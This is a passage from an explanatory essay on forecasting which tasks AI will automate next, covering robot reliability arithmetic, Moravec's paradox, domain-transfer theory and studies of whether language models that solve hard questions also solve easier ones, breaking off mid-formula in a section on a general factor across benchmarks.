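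If touch is the obstacle, overcoming it could also make many tasks feasible at once, including those involving buttons, zips and matches. Brooks describes an attempt to record touch at MIT, where researchers fixed a robot hand to a glove. The wearer moves the robot's fingers by moving their own, and sensors on the robot hand record what it touches. He regards this as a step beyond collecting video, but far from capturing everything a person feels.

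### Reliability

A robot that has every skill a task requires may still not be reliable enough to do it. Suppose a chore has n steps that must all succeed, and the robot completes each with probability p. If failures are independent and the robot cannot retry, it completes the chore with probability pⁿ. For a ten-step chore, that is about 60 percent when p is 95 percent and about 90 percent when p is 99 percent.

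| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

By the same arithmetic, Memo's record of 778 successes on 785 garments implies about an 84 percent chance of finishing a basket of 20 without a failure. A robot that fails on fewer than 1 percent of garments can therefore still leave a family with something to fix in about one basket out of six.

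If steps tend to fail together, for instance because one slippery fabric causes all the failures, whole chores succeed more often than the formula predicts. For ten steps at 95 percent each, the chore's success rate can be anywhere from 50 to 95 percent, depending on how the failures overlap. Retries help even more. If a robot notices every failed step and gets one fresh attempt at it, its success rate rises from 95 to 99.75 percent per step, and from 60 to about 98 percent for the ten-step chore. Teaching a robot to notice its mistakes may therefore improve its success at a long chore more than teaching it to fold better.

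The table also gives sceptics a reason to be cautious, because a modest improvement in each step can make a seemingly hopeless task feasible. Improving per-step success from 95 to 99 percent raises the success rate on a 100-step chore from almost zero to more than one in three.

Brooks expects such improvements to come slowly. His third law of AI is that unless developers restrict where a system operates, it will meet a long tail of rare special cases that take decades to find and fix. In a laundry basket, these might include a tissue in a pocket or a child's costume with wings. A person handles them using general knowledge unrelated to laundry, but a machine without that knowledge needs training for each one.

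Rare cases are also slow to find. Suppose a mishap occurs once in 100,000 loads and a household does 200 loads a year. Robots in 20 homes would encounter it about once in 25 years, while robots in 10,000 homes would encounter it about every 18 days. How long Brooks's "decades" last therefore depends heavily on how many robots are working, and on whether broad pretraining lets a robot handle a case it has never encountered.

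Brooks calls all the fixes AI-complete, meaning each would take a more powerful AI system than the one being fixed. That seems too strong, since a robot can put aside anything it does not recognise. Brooks himself recommends putting "boxes" around AI systems to control where people use them, and Sunday did this by limiting which garments its test covered.

Brooks (2025) says in *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale* that a technology needs at least ten years of steady improvement after laboratory demonstrations of the target task before it is cheap and works 99.9 percent of the time. Each further nine takes another ten years. On this rule, a chore that robots first demonstrated in 2025 would reach 99.9 percent in 2035 at the earliest and 99.99 percent in 2045. Even at folding, Memo would have to cut its failures about ninefold to reach 99.9 percent. The rule reflects long experience of building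 and selling robots, but it is only a rule of thumb, and each nine need not take the same time.

### Brooks's recent forecasts

Every January, Brooks reviews the forecasts he made in 2018. In the 2026 scorecard, he judged that they had held up well and that he had been "a little too optimistic" overall. He acknowledged real progress in AI coding assistants but described them as a narrow use. He predicted that the robot dexterity available for practical use would "remain pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036.

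*House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (July 2026) said that nobody had yet demonstrated, even in a laboratory, a robot that could get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter. It described the homes in humanoid videos as film sets with wide, clear walkways.

One of his claims is already out of date. In January he wrote that humanoid companies' plans for customers' homes all involved remote operators. Sunday reports that Memo's home trial in the autumn ran almost entirely without them. But Memo has wheels and was doing one chore, so the trial is only weak evidence against his doubts about walking robots that can do everything.

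In August, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks offered a broader explanation for bad forecasts. He argued that people confuse the different speeds of research, hype, large-scale deployment and economic change. A new idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. A "gold rush" follows, with major improvements every six months or so, and observers expect everything else to move at that pace. But he considers making something work at scale orders of magnitude harder than satisfying the first few dozen customers.

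A reader asked whether such cycles might now be getting shorter. Brooks answered that this was the mistake of thinking "this time is different". But his own forecast generalises from Unix and self-driving cars to household robots, so he too has to show that whatever slowed the old cases will also slow the new one. For hardware, he can point out that robots still need factories and supply chains. His case is weaker where progress depends mainly on software that a company can send to every robot it has already sold.

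## The case that data and feedback, not resemblance, decide which tasks fall next

Some forecasters accept that success on one task can spread to others, but doubt that people can tell which ones by looking at the tasks. They expect that machines will next learn tasks for which they have plenty of data and an easy way to check whether they succeeded. These tasks may look nothing like the ones machines can already do. This view is based on an observation by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Ege Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, has built a forecasting method on that observation.

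### Moravec's paradox

By 1965, computers could prove theorems in geometry and solve calculus problems. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) recalls the shock when researchers at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to their computers in the early 1970s. The reasoning programs did about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed. When Moravec wrote, Carnegie Mellon had produced two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but roboticists could still build only a complex and unreliable machine to move the pieces. People think of choosing a chess move and making it as parts of one activity, and they find making it trivial.

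Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. For hundreds of millions of years, our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving, so large parts of the brain became efficient at both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are bad at it. They don't notice how good they are at seeing and moving because everyone else is equally good.

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) compared human abilities to a landscape that computers slowly flood, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction at the peaks. Language models do not fit this map well, because they can hold a conversation, which is a large part of social interaction, while robots still struggle with hand-eye coordination.

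The age of a skill cannot fully explain how hard it is to automate. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, points out that basic communication is also very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Age also doesn't explain why some movements are harder for robots than others. Gordon (2025), in *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard*, reports that many humanoid robots can do acrobatics but struggle to climb stairs or pick up a glass of water. Like Brooks, Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild AI, attributes this to feedback: a person picking up a bottle uses sight to keep correcting the movement.

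Erdil therefore adds a condition. An old skill should be hard to automate if getting better at it also greatly helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Communication fails this condition, because an animal gains little from communicating well when the rest of its species cannot.

He also explains that evolution must have shaped the way the brain learns, because the genome is far too small to specify the strength of each of the brain's about 100 trillion connections. A child can learn to handle cloth from modest experience because people inherit very good methods for learning to see and move. Developers without equally good methods have to compensate with more data.

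Erdil gives data as much weight as evolution, and expects a task to be solved early if evolution did little to prepare people for it and developers can give a machine far more training data than a person sees in a lifetime. Language meets both conditions, so fluent chatbots came before autonomous household robots. The company Physical Intelligence goes further and attributes Moravec's paradox to a lack of data.

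In December 2024 Erdil predicted that AI would take over the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering and digital art before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons. This order has held up so far, but the forecast was fairly safe because language models could already write code. For other tasks, he suggested that the more the best people outperform the typical person after equal training, the sooner AI should take the task over. He warned that this rough test does not always work.

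### The limits of extrapolation

*What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) contrasts two ways to forecast AI. One extrapolates from past progress. The other starts from what a task requires, such as computing power, training data and ways of checking success, and often uses the human brain as a benchmark.

Erdil thinks extrapolation is often the better method for tasks that machines can already do at some minimal level. If robots folded 40 percent of shirts correctly last year and 60 percent this year, a forecaster can extend that trend, but there is no trend to extend for fastening a button if every robot fails at it. Without a trend, forecasters tend to assume that AI will gradually expand from the tasks it can do into adjacent ones. Erdil rejects this assumption because new methods can produce abilities that are not adjacent to the old ones.

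One of his examples is a 2016 table by Andrew Ng of what AI could do. It omitted the abilities that stood out by 2025: question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics. The accompanying article, *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now* (Ng, 2016), attributed almost all recent progress to supervised learning, in which developers show a system many inputs paired with the right responses. A photo tagger, for instance, needed tens to hundreds of thousands of labelled pictures. A reader who expected AI to keep working this way could have predicted better photo taggers but not chatbots. The omissions count less against Ng himself, since he was describing the present and wrote that a breakthrough might make higher levels of intelligence possible.

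Erdil makes a similar complaint about economists who called AI systems "prediction machines". The phrase suited the systems of 2012 to 2019, when supervised learning dominated and AI mostly sorted or scored things, but it was a poor guide to which tasks would follow. Language models still literally predict the next word, yet few people who thought of AI this way would have expected it to write programs.

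His most detailed example is the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would raise American productivity by only about 0.7 percent in total over ten years. Erdil reconstructs it from four figures. Language models could affect about 20 percent of tasks, measured by wages, and 23 percent of those would be worth the cost of automating. Automation would cut the labour cost of these tasks by 30 percent, and labour is half of their total cost, so the total cost would fall by 15 percent.

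Share of tasks automated: 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6 percent

Productivity gain on those tasks: 1 / 0.85 − 1 ≈ 17.6 percent

Overall gain: 0.046 × 0.176 ≈ 0.8 percent

Erdil considers this reasonable for a technology that amounts to better language models. He objects that the 20 percent describes what such models can do now, while the forecast covers ten years. If AI came to affect 60 percent of tasks and half of those were worth automating (both numbers are invented), the same arithmetic would give about 5.3 percent, even if the saving on each task stayed the same.

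MIT Sloan summarises Acemoglu as saying that people have mostly used generative AI for "easy-to-learn tasks", in which the action leads directly to the outcome and success is easy to measure. He expects smaller gains, at least at first, from hard tasks such as diagnosing a persistent cough. Acemoglu and Erdil therefore both think feedback matters, but they disagree about how many hard tasks developers will bring within reach in ten years.

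Erdil's examples show that extrapolation can miss new abilities, but he chose them because extrapolation had failed in those cases. They do not show how often adjacent tasks followed as expected, or that anyone reasoning from the brain in 2016 would have foreseen the abilities missing from Ng's table.

### Forecasting from the brain

Erdil attributes differences in performance between AI systems and brains to compute, data and algorithms. Since a brain can do any mental task that people do, a machine with the brain's resources should be able to do it too. He lists four resources that would be enough:

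- about 10¹⁵ calculations per second while the system is running
- about 10²⁴ calculations for training, which is 10¹⁵ per second for the billion seconds that a person lives by about age 30
- as much training data as a person takes in over a lifetime
- a learning algorithm as good as the brain's

He believes developers already have the first three for most tasks and lack the algorithm. Evolution found one, and he estimates that its search cannot have taken more than the equivalent of 10⁴⁵ calculations. Humanity's own search had used somewhere between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ by 2025, and he expected the total to grow a thousandfold by 2030. He then assumes that each tenfold increase is equally likely to be the one that finds the algorithm. From 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁵ there are 15 such increases, and developers would make three by 2030:

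3 / 15 = 20 percent

Erdil halves this to 10 percent because the model may be wrong, then argues that the true figure should be higher because developers can use extra computing power to compensate for a worse algorithm.

Estimates of the brain's computing power are very uncertain. Moravec put it at 10¹³ operations per second in 1991 and 10¹⁴ in 1998, and Erdil's 2024 range ran from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶. The units are not quite the same, but these figures differ by up to a factor of 1,000. That is about ten years of progress if computing power doubles every year, or twenty if it doubles every two years. The assumption that each tenfold increase is equally likely to succeed matters at least as much, and Erdil offers it only as a cautious way of handling ignorance. The calculation also gives one probability for AI as a whole, without distinguishing ironing from theorem proving, so predicting the order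 of tasks requires the separate argument about evolution and data.

Moravec's own forecasts show how poorly this method can predict dates. In 1991 he expected general-purpose robots that could clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients to appear between 2000 and 2010. He thought they would need a billion operations per second. By his later account, individual AI programs had half of that by 1998, and the amount was doubling every year. The robots did not appear on time even though the computing power did. He had also listed neural networks among the "fads" of the 1980s, although they later became the basis of the robot models that fold laundry. Forecasters could use his estimate to predict when computing power would stop being an obstacle, but they also needed to know about the other obstacles.

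### What makes tasks close for a machine

The claim that success spreads to tasks that are "close for a machine" can become circular, because anyone can call a task close after a machine has done it. A forecaster needs conditions to check beforehand, and the evidence so far suggests five.

The new task should use inputs and actions that the machine already handles. Developers need enough data covering whatever is new about it. They also need reliable feedback that is easy to get, so that the system can learn from many attempts. A programming model can run its code against tests in seconds, whereas a doctor may wait weeks to learn whether a diagnosis was right.

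The new task should also tolerate errors about as well as the old one. Ng's examples of jobs that take a person less than a second of thought include spotting abusive posts and deciding whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian. A system that misses one case in a hundred may be useful for the first job but is not for the second. Finally, the hardware must be physically able to do the new task.

The table applies these conditions to a robot that already folds shirts well. The entries are rough judgements, which tests could overturn.

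| Condition | Folding towels | Ironing a shirt | Buttoning a shirt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar inputs and actions | Yes | Partly: the cloth is familiar, but pressing it with a hot tool is new | Partly: the cloth is familiar, but the finger movements are much finer |
| Enough data | Needs little more | Needs new recordings | Needs new recordings, perhaps including touch |
| Cheap, trustworthy feedback | A photo shows the result | A photo shows the creases, but a bad attempt can ruin the shirt | A photo shows whether the button is through the hole |
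| Similar tolerance for error | Yes | No: mistakes can cause burns or fires | Mostly: a failed attempt usually does little harm |
| Suitable hardware | Yes | Perhaps: the robot must hold an iron and control its pressure | Perhaps not: simple grippers may be too clumsy |

Ironing a shirt and buttoning it are related tasks, but they are difficult for different reasons. Better fingers would help mainly with buttoning, and a safer way to practise would help mainly with ironing. Developers can sometimes make up for a weakness in one area with strength in another, such as by using more data to compensate for a poor learning algorithm, but no amount of data will enable a gripper to make a movement that its joints do not allow. A forecaster should therefore look for the requirement that is furthest from being met, since meeting several others may not compensate for it.

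### A bound on transfer

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, stated mathematically how far success on one set of cases guarantees success on another. Their theorem covers rules that give yes-or-no answers. Suppose a folding robot uses a rule h to decide from a camera image whether a point on the cloth is a good place to grip. It has learnt the rule from shirts (the source, S) and must now apply it to towels (the target, T). Leaving out a term for the uncertainty of estimating from limited samples, the theorem is:

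ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here ε_S(h) is the rule's error rate on shirts and ε_T(h) is its error rate on towels.

The distance d(S, T) measures how differently the available rules behave on the two kinds of image. If two rules that the robot could have learnt disagree on 5 percent of shirt images and 15 percent of towel images, the gap for that pair is 10 percentage points. The largest such gap for any pair of rules is ½ d. A difference between shirts and towels that affects none of the rules does not increase d, however obvious it is to a person.

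The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error rates on shirts and towels that any single rule can achieve. If "grip an outer corner" works for both, λ is small. If good places to grip a shirt look just like bad places to grip a towel, no single rule works for both, so λ is large and learning from shirts alone guarantees little about towels.

The proof follows from counting disagreements. Suppose the robot's rule is wrong on 2 percent of shirt images, and the best joint rule is wrong on 1 percent of shirts and 2 percent of towels. The two rules can then disagree on at most 3 percent of shirts, since at least one of them must be wrong whenever they differ. If ½ d is 10 percentage points, they disagree on at most 13 percent of towels. The joint rule is wrong on 2 percent of towels, so the robot's rule is wrong on at most 15 percent. The formula gives the same total:

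0.02 + 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.15

Developers can estimate a version of the distance before the robot tries to fold a towel. They train a program to tell shirt images from towel images, and the harder this is, the closer the two sets are. Ben-David and colleagues tried the approach on Amazon reviews. They trained classifiers to judge whether reviews of other products were positive or negative, then tested them on clothing reviews. People use different words to praise a novel and a deep fryer, even though a person would call judging the two reviews the same task. Classifiers trained on products that were further from clothing by this measure made more errors.

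This answers the charge of circularity, because someone can measure closeness before seeing the result. But the bound only sets a ceiling on the error, and the real error may be far lower. In the review experiment, the distance alone was well above one half for books and DVDs, so the ceiling was higher than the error rate of random guessing. The authors explained that they did not mean these values as estimates of the true error.

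The value of λ is also unknown in advance. Estimating it takes labelled examples from the new task, and a developer with enough of those would not need to rely on transfer. The researchers could reasonably assume that λ was negligible for reviews, because words of praise mostly mean the same thing everywhere, but nobody can assume that it is negligible for an unfamiliar chore.

The theorem also treats each decision as a separate case drawn from a fixed source, but a robot's bad grip changes the cloth and therefore the next image the robot has to judge. Finally, the bound covers only direct spillover, in which the robot applies the old rule without further training.

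### Negative transfer

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Negative Transfer*, call transfer negative when data or knowledge from a source reduces performance on the target. The comparison is with a system that never had the source data:

transfer = performance on the new task with the old data − performance without it

A robot trained on shirts and then on a few towels might keep searching each towel for a collar. Transfer is negative if it folds towels worse than a robot trained only on those few towels. Even if it folds them badly, transfer may still be positive, because the robot without shirt data might do even worse.

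Whether data from an old task helps with a new one depends on how much data there is for the new task. With only a few towel examples, a robot can easily mistake a coincidence for a pattern, and thousands of shirt examples help prevent this. But the shirt examples also introduce a bias that adding more of them doesn't remove. Once there are enough towel examples, this bias hurts more than the extra data helps.

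In one illustration with values close to those of the review experiment, Ben-David and colleagues put the turning point at about 3,130 examples of the new task. Beyond that, their error bound is lowest when the old data is ignored, even if its supply is unlimited. The turning point is inversely proportional to the square of the total distance between the tasks, including λ. Halving that distance would raise it to about 12,500 examples, so data from a close task remains useful for longer.

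Developers can try to prevent negative transfer by choosing their data. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018) filtered out unrelated source data in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*. This improved all the transfer methods they tested and largely avoided negative transfer. The survey by Zhang and colleagues reviews about fifty approaches, including ways to estimate how similar two datasets are before combining them.

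Recent work suggests that mixing training data from different robots need not harm performance. In *Qwen-VLA* (2026), models trained on several robot bodies performed about as well as models trained on one. *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (2026) found that data from other robots improved performance on unseen tasks but made no statistically significant difference on tasks the model had already seen.

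The same data can also become useful as a model improves. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) added videos of people doing tasks to the training of robot models that had received different amounts of pretraining. The videos did not help models that had received none or a quarter of the full pretraining, but they produced significant gains in models that had received three quarters or all of it. On one task, the videos may have made performance worse until the model had received more than half of the pretraining.

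The physical difference between a person's hand and a robot's gripper stayed the same throughout the experiment, but the model treated them as more alike after more pretraining. A measurement of the distance between two tasks can therefore go out of date when developers train a better model. If Sunday finds that folding data does not help Memo to iron, that result will apply to the current model and may not hold for the next one.

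## Whether language models that solve hard problems also solve easier ones

Language models are useful for testing whether solving a hard task implies solving an easier one, because researchers can ask thousands of questions, repeat any of them and mark most answers automatically. In tests from 2024, the best models usually solved an easy question if they had solved a harder one that contained it, but they still made mistakes on questions that people find very easy.

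### Harder questions that contain easier ones

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*, introduced ConsisEval, a test pairing each easy question with a harder one that requires everything the easy one does and more. For example, one easy question asks how many bedrooms John's houses have in total, given the number of houses and the number of bedrooms in each. The harder version adds that each bedroom has two windows and asks for the total number of windows. The easy questions came from public tests, with 298 in maths, 164 in programming and 270 in following instructions. GPT-4 drafted the harder versions, and people chose the best drafts and corrected them.

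Unlike the tea-making robot, which picks up the kettle in the same attempt, a model answers ConsisEval's two questions separately, so it can count the windows correctly and then miscount the bedrooms. The consistency score is the probability that a model gets the easy question right, given that it got the harder one right. These invented counts for 100 pairs show how it works:

| | Hard question right | Hard question wrong | Total |
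|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question right | 57 | 23 | 80 |
| Easy question wrong | 3 | 17 | 20 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

P(easy right given hard right) = 57 / 60 = 95 percent

A forecaster who doesn't know how the model did on the hard questions would expect it to get 80 percent of the easy ones right. The model solves the hard question in 57 of the 80 pairs where it gets the easy one right (71 percent), and in 3 of the 20 where it gets the easy one wrong (15 percent). Success on the hard question is therefore about 4.75 times as likely when the model gets the easy one right as when it gets it wrong, and this figure is the likelihood ratio.

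A model may answer the same question differently each time, so Yang and colleagues asked repeatedly and estimated the probability of a correct answer. If P(aᵢ) is that probability for the easy question in pair i, and P(bᵢ) is the probability for the hard one, then:

consistency score = Σ P(aᵢ)P(bᵢ) / Σ P(bᵢ)

GPT-4 Turbo had the highest average score of the 19 models tested, at 92.2 percent. The lowest was 51 percent. GPT-4 Turbo's results by subject were:

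| Subject | Hard questions right | Easy questions right | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 80.8% | 85.5% | 88.1% |
| Following instructions | 74.4% | 84.2% | 91.8% |
| Maths | 92.8% | 96.2% | 96.8% |

GPT-4 Turbo got 88.6 percent of the easy questions right on average, so most of the 92.2 percent reflects its general ability on easy questions. Knowing that it had solved the harder version of a question adds less than 4 points, and only 0.6 points in maths. For a weaker model, solving the harder version was more informative, but the model still often failed the easier one. Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, got 34.3 percent of the easy maths questions right overall and 57.9 percent of those whose harder version it had solved.

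Yang and colleagues also estimated how high each consistency score could have been for a model of similar ability. In programming, GPT-4 Turbo scored 88.1 percent. Its accuracy on easy questions was 85.5 percent and its estimated maximum score was 93.0 percent, so it was only about a third of the way from the first figure to the second. More capable models usually had higher consistency scores, partly because they got more easy questions right overall.

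Training on hard problems improved consistency more than training on easy ones. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on sets of 2,500 school maths problems, varying the share that took many steps to solve. Consistency generally rose with the share of hard problems, although a set with 80 percent hard problems did better than one with only hard problems. Hard worked examples in the prompt also helped more than easy ones. The fine-tuning experiment covered one small model and one subject, so it is modest evidence that developers can concentrate on hard problems without making a model worse at easy ones.

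The scores may be too high, because models could have seen the public easy questions in training. OpenAI had reported that 25 percent of HumanEval, the source of the easy programming questions, had leaked into its training data. The study also did not compare the models with people. In theory a person should score 100 percent, but people also make careless mistakes.

### Errors on questions that people find easy

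Most hard tasks do not include the easier tasks that forecasters want to predict. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested the weaker inference that a model that can answer hard questions can also answer easier ones of the same type. They gave 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families additions, anagrams, geography and science questions, and tasks such as reformatting text. They rated each question's difficulty from 0 to 100, based on the percentage of people that survey participants expected to fail it. Unscrambling "efe" scored 18, and "ngiotuq" scored 50.

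Models generally made more mistakes on questions that people find harder, but their accuracy did not reach 100 percent even on the easiest ones. No LLaMA model got 60 percent right at the lowest level of difficulty, after an adjustment for guessing in science. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions. In science, however, it made almost no errors up to medium difficulty.

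Zhou and colleagues suggest that this pattern might arise because developers try to raise total scores, which they can do without fixing every easy error, and because larger training sets may give more weight to difficult examples. The second explanation is hard to reconcile with ConsisEval, in which training on hard examples made a model more consistent. However, the two studies measured different things, and neither experimented with the training of a leading model.

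Users could not rely on a model to decline questions it could not answer. Early models often gave no usable answer, while later ones more often gave a plausible wrong one. People checking the answers reliably caught errors on easy questions only in addition and anagram tasks.

### How people make the inference

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studies how people revise their expectations of a model after seeing one of its answers, which it calls the human generalization function. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could change their estimate. The study collected 18,972 such examples, with questions from 79 tasks.

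For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that would change people's minds, and used it to choose more of the later questions. BERT's predictions also suggest that people react more to failures. On average, it predicted a 46 percent chance that someone would revise their estimate after a wrong answer and a 32 percent chance after a right one.

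In an example from the paper, a better model leads to worse results. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is easier. A user might give the first model only arithmetic and get no errors. The same user might see the second model do multivariable calculus and then trust it with all three subjects. If each subject has the same number of questions, a third of the second model's answers will be wrong.

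The researchers then compared eight real models with people's expectations, as estimated by BERT. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 matched those expectations best, scoring 0.569 out of 1. It came last when mistakes were weighted to represent a user who would rely on a model only if at least 99 percent confident that it would answer correctly. They concluded that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse on the uses people choose for them.

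This result is weaker than it sounds. At the 99 percent threshold, GPT-4 scored 0.379 and the best model, the much smaller Alpaca 7B, scored 0.392. A wrong answer there counts 99 times as much as a right one, and the score is adjusted for how many wrong answers each model gave, so it mainly measures how much people would have doubted the wrong answers. People's average confidence in those answers was about 62 percent for GPT-4 and 61 percent for Alpaca. GPT-4 could still have done less harm overall if it gave fewer wrong answers.

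Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people assume that what is hard for a person is hard for a machine. They used 414 multiple-choice maths problems from international school tests and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 got 82 percent of the problems right, compared with 67 percent for the average person, and its accuracy was unrelated to how hard people found them.

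On average, participants gave ChatGPT about a 90 percent chance of solving the easiest problems and a 65 percent chance of solving the hardest. They raised their expectations more after seeing it solve a hard problem than an easy one, and lowered them more after seeing it fail an easy problem than a hard one. This made them too confident about ChatGPT 3.5 on the easy problems in this set and not confident enough on the hard ones, though it would have been a sensible way to judge a person.

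Zhou and colleagues found human difficulty useful while Dreyfuss and Raux found it useless, possibly because the *Nature* questions covered a much wider range of difficulty, including sums with numbers of up to 100 digits. Human difficulty might distinguish adding two-digit numbers from adding 100-digit ones, but not one school maths problem from another.

The mistake can persist after plenty of feedback. In another experiment, participants repeatedly chose whether to give a problem to a person or an AI, then saw whether it was solved. People solved 78 percent of the easy problems and 23 percent of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66 percent of both. Giving people the easy problems and the AI the hard ones would have worked best, with an average success rate of 72 percent. After 60 choices, 34 percent of participants still gave the AI everything. When the researchers presented the AI as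 a "black box" with no name or other human features, only 15 percent did. Each group had fewer than 60 people, and the researchers had chosen problems that made this mistake especially likely.

An earlier experiment, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), similarly found that people expected an AI's abilities to be closely related even after seeing evidence that they were not.

### Slips, misreadings and missing abilities

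A language model may fail an easy question for at least three reasons: it made a random slip, it misread the question, or it lacks an ability the question requires. Only a missing ability shows that a model can solve a hard problem without being able to solve an easier one. Slips and misreadings still matter to anyone who needs the easy task done reliably.

Testers can often distinguish them by repeating and rewording the question:

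| Cause | Same question again | Clearer wording |
|---|---|---|
| Random slip | Usually right | Usually right |
| Misreading | Often wrong in the same way | Usually right |
| Missing ability | Usually wrong | Usually wrong |

A consistency score cannot separate these causes. Suppose model A gets each easy question right 92 percent of the time, while model B gets the same 92 percent of them right every time and always fails the other 8 percent. If both solve every harder question, both have a consistency score of 92 percent. But a user who asks each easy question five times and takes the majority answer will get about 99.5 percent right from A, assuming its errors are independent, and 92 percent from B.

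A model that solves the harder question in a ConsisEval pair has normally used the abilities the easy one needs, so a failure on the easy one is more likely to come from a slip or misreading than from a missing ability. Yang and colleagues looked at maths pairs where GPT-4 was more likely to solve the hard question than the easy one. On one easy question, it correctly worked out that it needed the time someone spent dancing on Tuesday, then used Thursday's figure. On another, it gave the cost of the tickets when the question asked for the cost of the travel. It also miscounted days by starting from Day 1 instead of Day 0. The researchers could not say why these errors occurred only in the easy versions.

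Zhou and colleagues describe a model that fails when told to "Add 3913 and 92" but succeeds with "3913 + 92 =". The model can evidently add these numbers, so the wording causes the failure. ChatGPT's failure to count the letters in "strawberry" may have been closer to a missing ability, since language models process text in fragments that often contain several letters.

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) used repeated runs to study such differences in four models. On questions the models found hard, a model behaved consistently from run to run in 61 cases and was consistently wrong in 52 of them, which suggests missing knowledge. In 69 other cases the model's behaviour varied, and in 27 of those it got the right answer at least once. However, when the researchers accepted partial matches to the correct answer, consistent behaviour again went with better answers, so some of the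 apparent failures may have been nearly correct.

### Newer models

All the models in the 2024 studies are now obsolete. The gap has probably narrowed on ordinary easy questions. The best evidence comes from ConsisEval, where Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 79.8 percent and its successor, Llama 3 70B, scored 91.9 percent. But nobody seems to have repeated ConsisEval or the *Nature* tests on the leading models of 2026.

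The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, still failed on some easy problems. After their paper, Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of similar failures in newer systems, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Because the examples were hand-picked, they show that such failures still happened but not how often. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) also describes models as solving hard problems while frequently failing simpler ones, but it cites earlier studies for this, including ConsisEval.

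*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) provides stronger evidence that models can solve hard problems but fail easier ones. It tested models on well-known maths and logic puzzles that had been changed to make them trivial. For example, a puzzle about ferrying animals across a river becomes trivial if the boat can hold them all at once. Models did very well on the original puzzles but tended to fail the trivial versions, partly because they had memorised the originals. They failed even when they could solve differently worded problems that needed the same logic.

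These failures look more like misreadings than an inability to reason, because the models answered as if they had been asked the famous puzzle. But noticing that a familiar problem has changed is also an ability, and some jobs depend on it. A lawyer, for example, needs to notice when one clause in a standard contract has been altered. The researchers designed the questions to expose this weakness, so the failure rate is weak evidence of how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use.

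*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) found that the number of moves a puzzle requires did not reliably predict whether a reasoning model could solve it. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs between pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. A model could make more than 100 correct moves there, yet models failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11. The paper concludes that it is hard to tell which problem is harder for a model without knowing its training data.

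People invent esoteric programming languages mostly as jokes or puzzles, and few programs are written in them. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) argues that models do badly in these languages because they have seen little training data, not because the problems are too hard. As evidence, it points out that models remain accurate on the same problems in Rust, a mainstream language that is less common in training data than Python.

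Another of its examples is less convincing. An AI agent tried 700 mathematical conjectures listed as open and dealt with 13 of them, eight by finding solutions that others had already published. The result is impressive as mathematics, but a success rate below 2 percent does not show that models stay accurate on very hard problems.

If the argument about data is right, even an easy problem can reveal an ability that a model lacks when the programming language is unfamiliar. A forecaster who sees a model solve a hard problem in Python should expect it to solve most easy ones in Python, but should be much less confident about an easy problem in a language with few published programs.

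## Whether progress in one domain goes with progress in others

Language models' scores in subjects as different as science, programming and puzzle games tend to rise together. A forecaster who knows how well a new model does mathematics can therefore usually make a fair guess at how well it writes software, even if learning mathematics did not help it do so. Skill may transfer poorly even between similar tasks, as when a model solves a problem in Python but fails the same problem in an obscure programming language.

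### One number for many tests

Suppose researchers give 50 models the same 12 tests, producing 600 scores. If one number per model is enough to reproduce most of the scores, the tests measure either one ability or several that go together. Psychologists developed this method, called factor analysis, to study people. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on many others, and Charles Spearman called the factor behind this tendency g.

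Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that "general intelligence" in this tradition refers to correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities somebody has. A machine could do hundreds of things and still have no general factor if being better at one did not go with being better at the others. Krakauer applies the method to 39 models from 2019 to 2025, treating them like people taking a battery of 14 tests.

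The simplest version of the model is:

score of model i on test j ≈ average score on test j + (weight of test j × g of model i)

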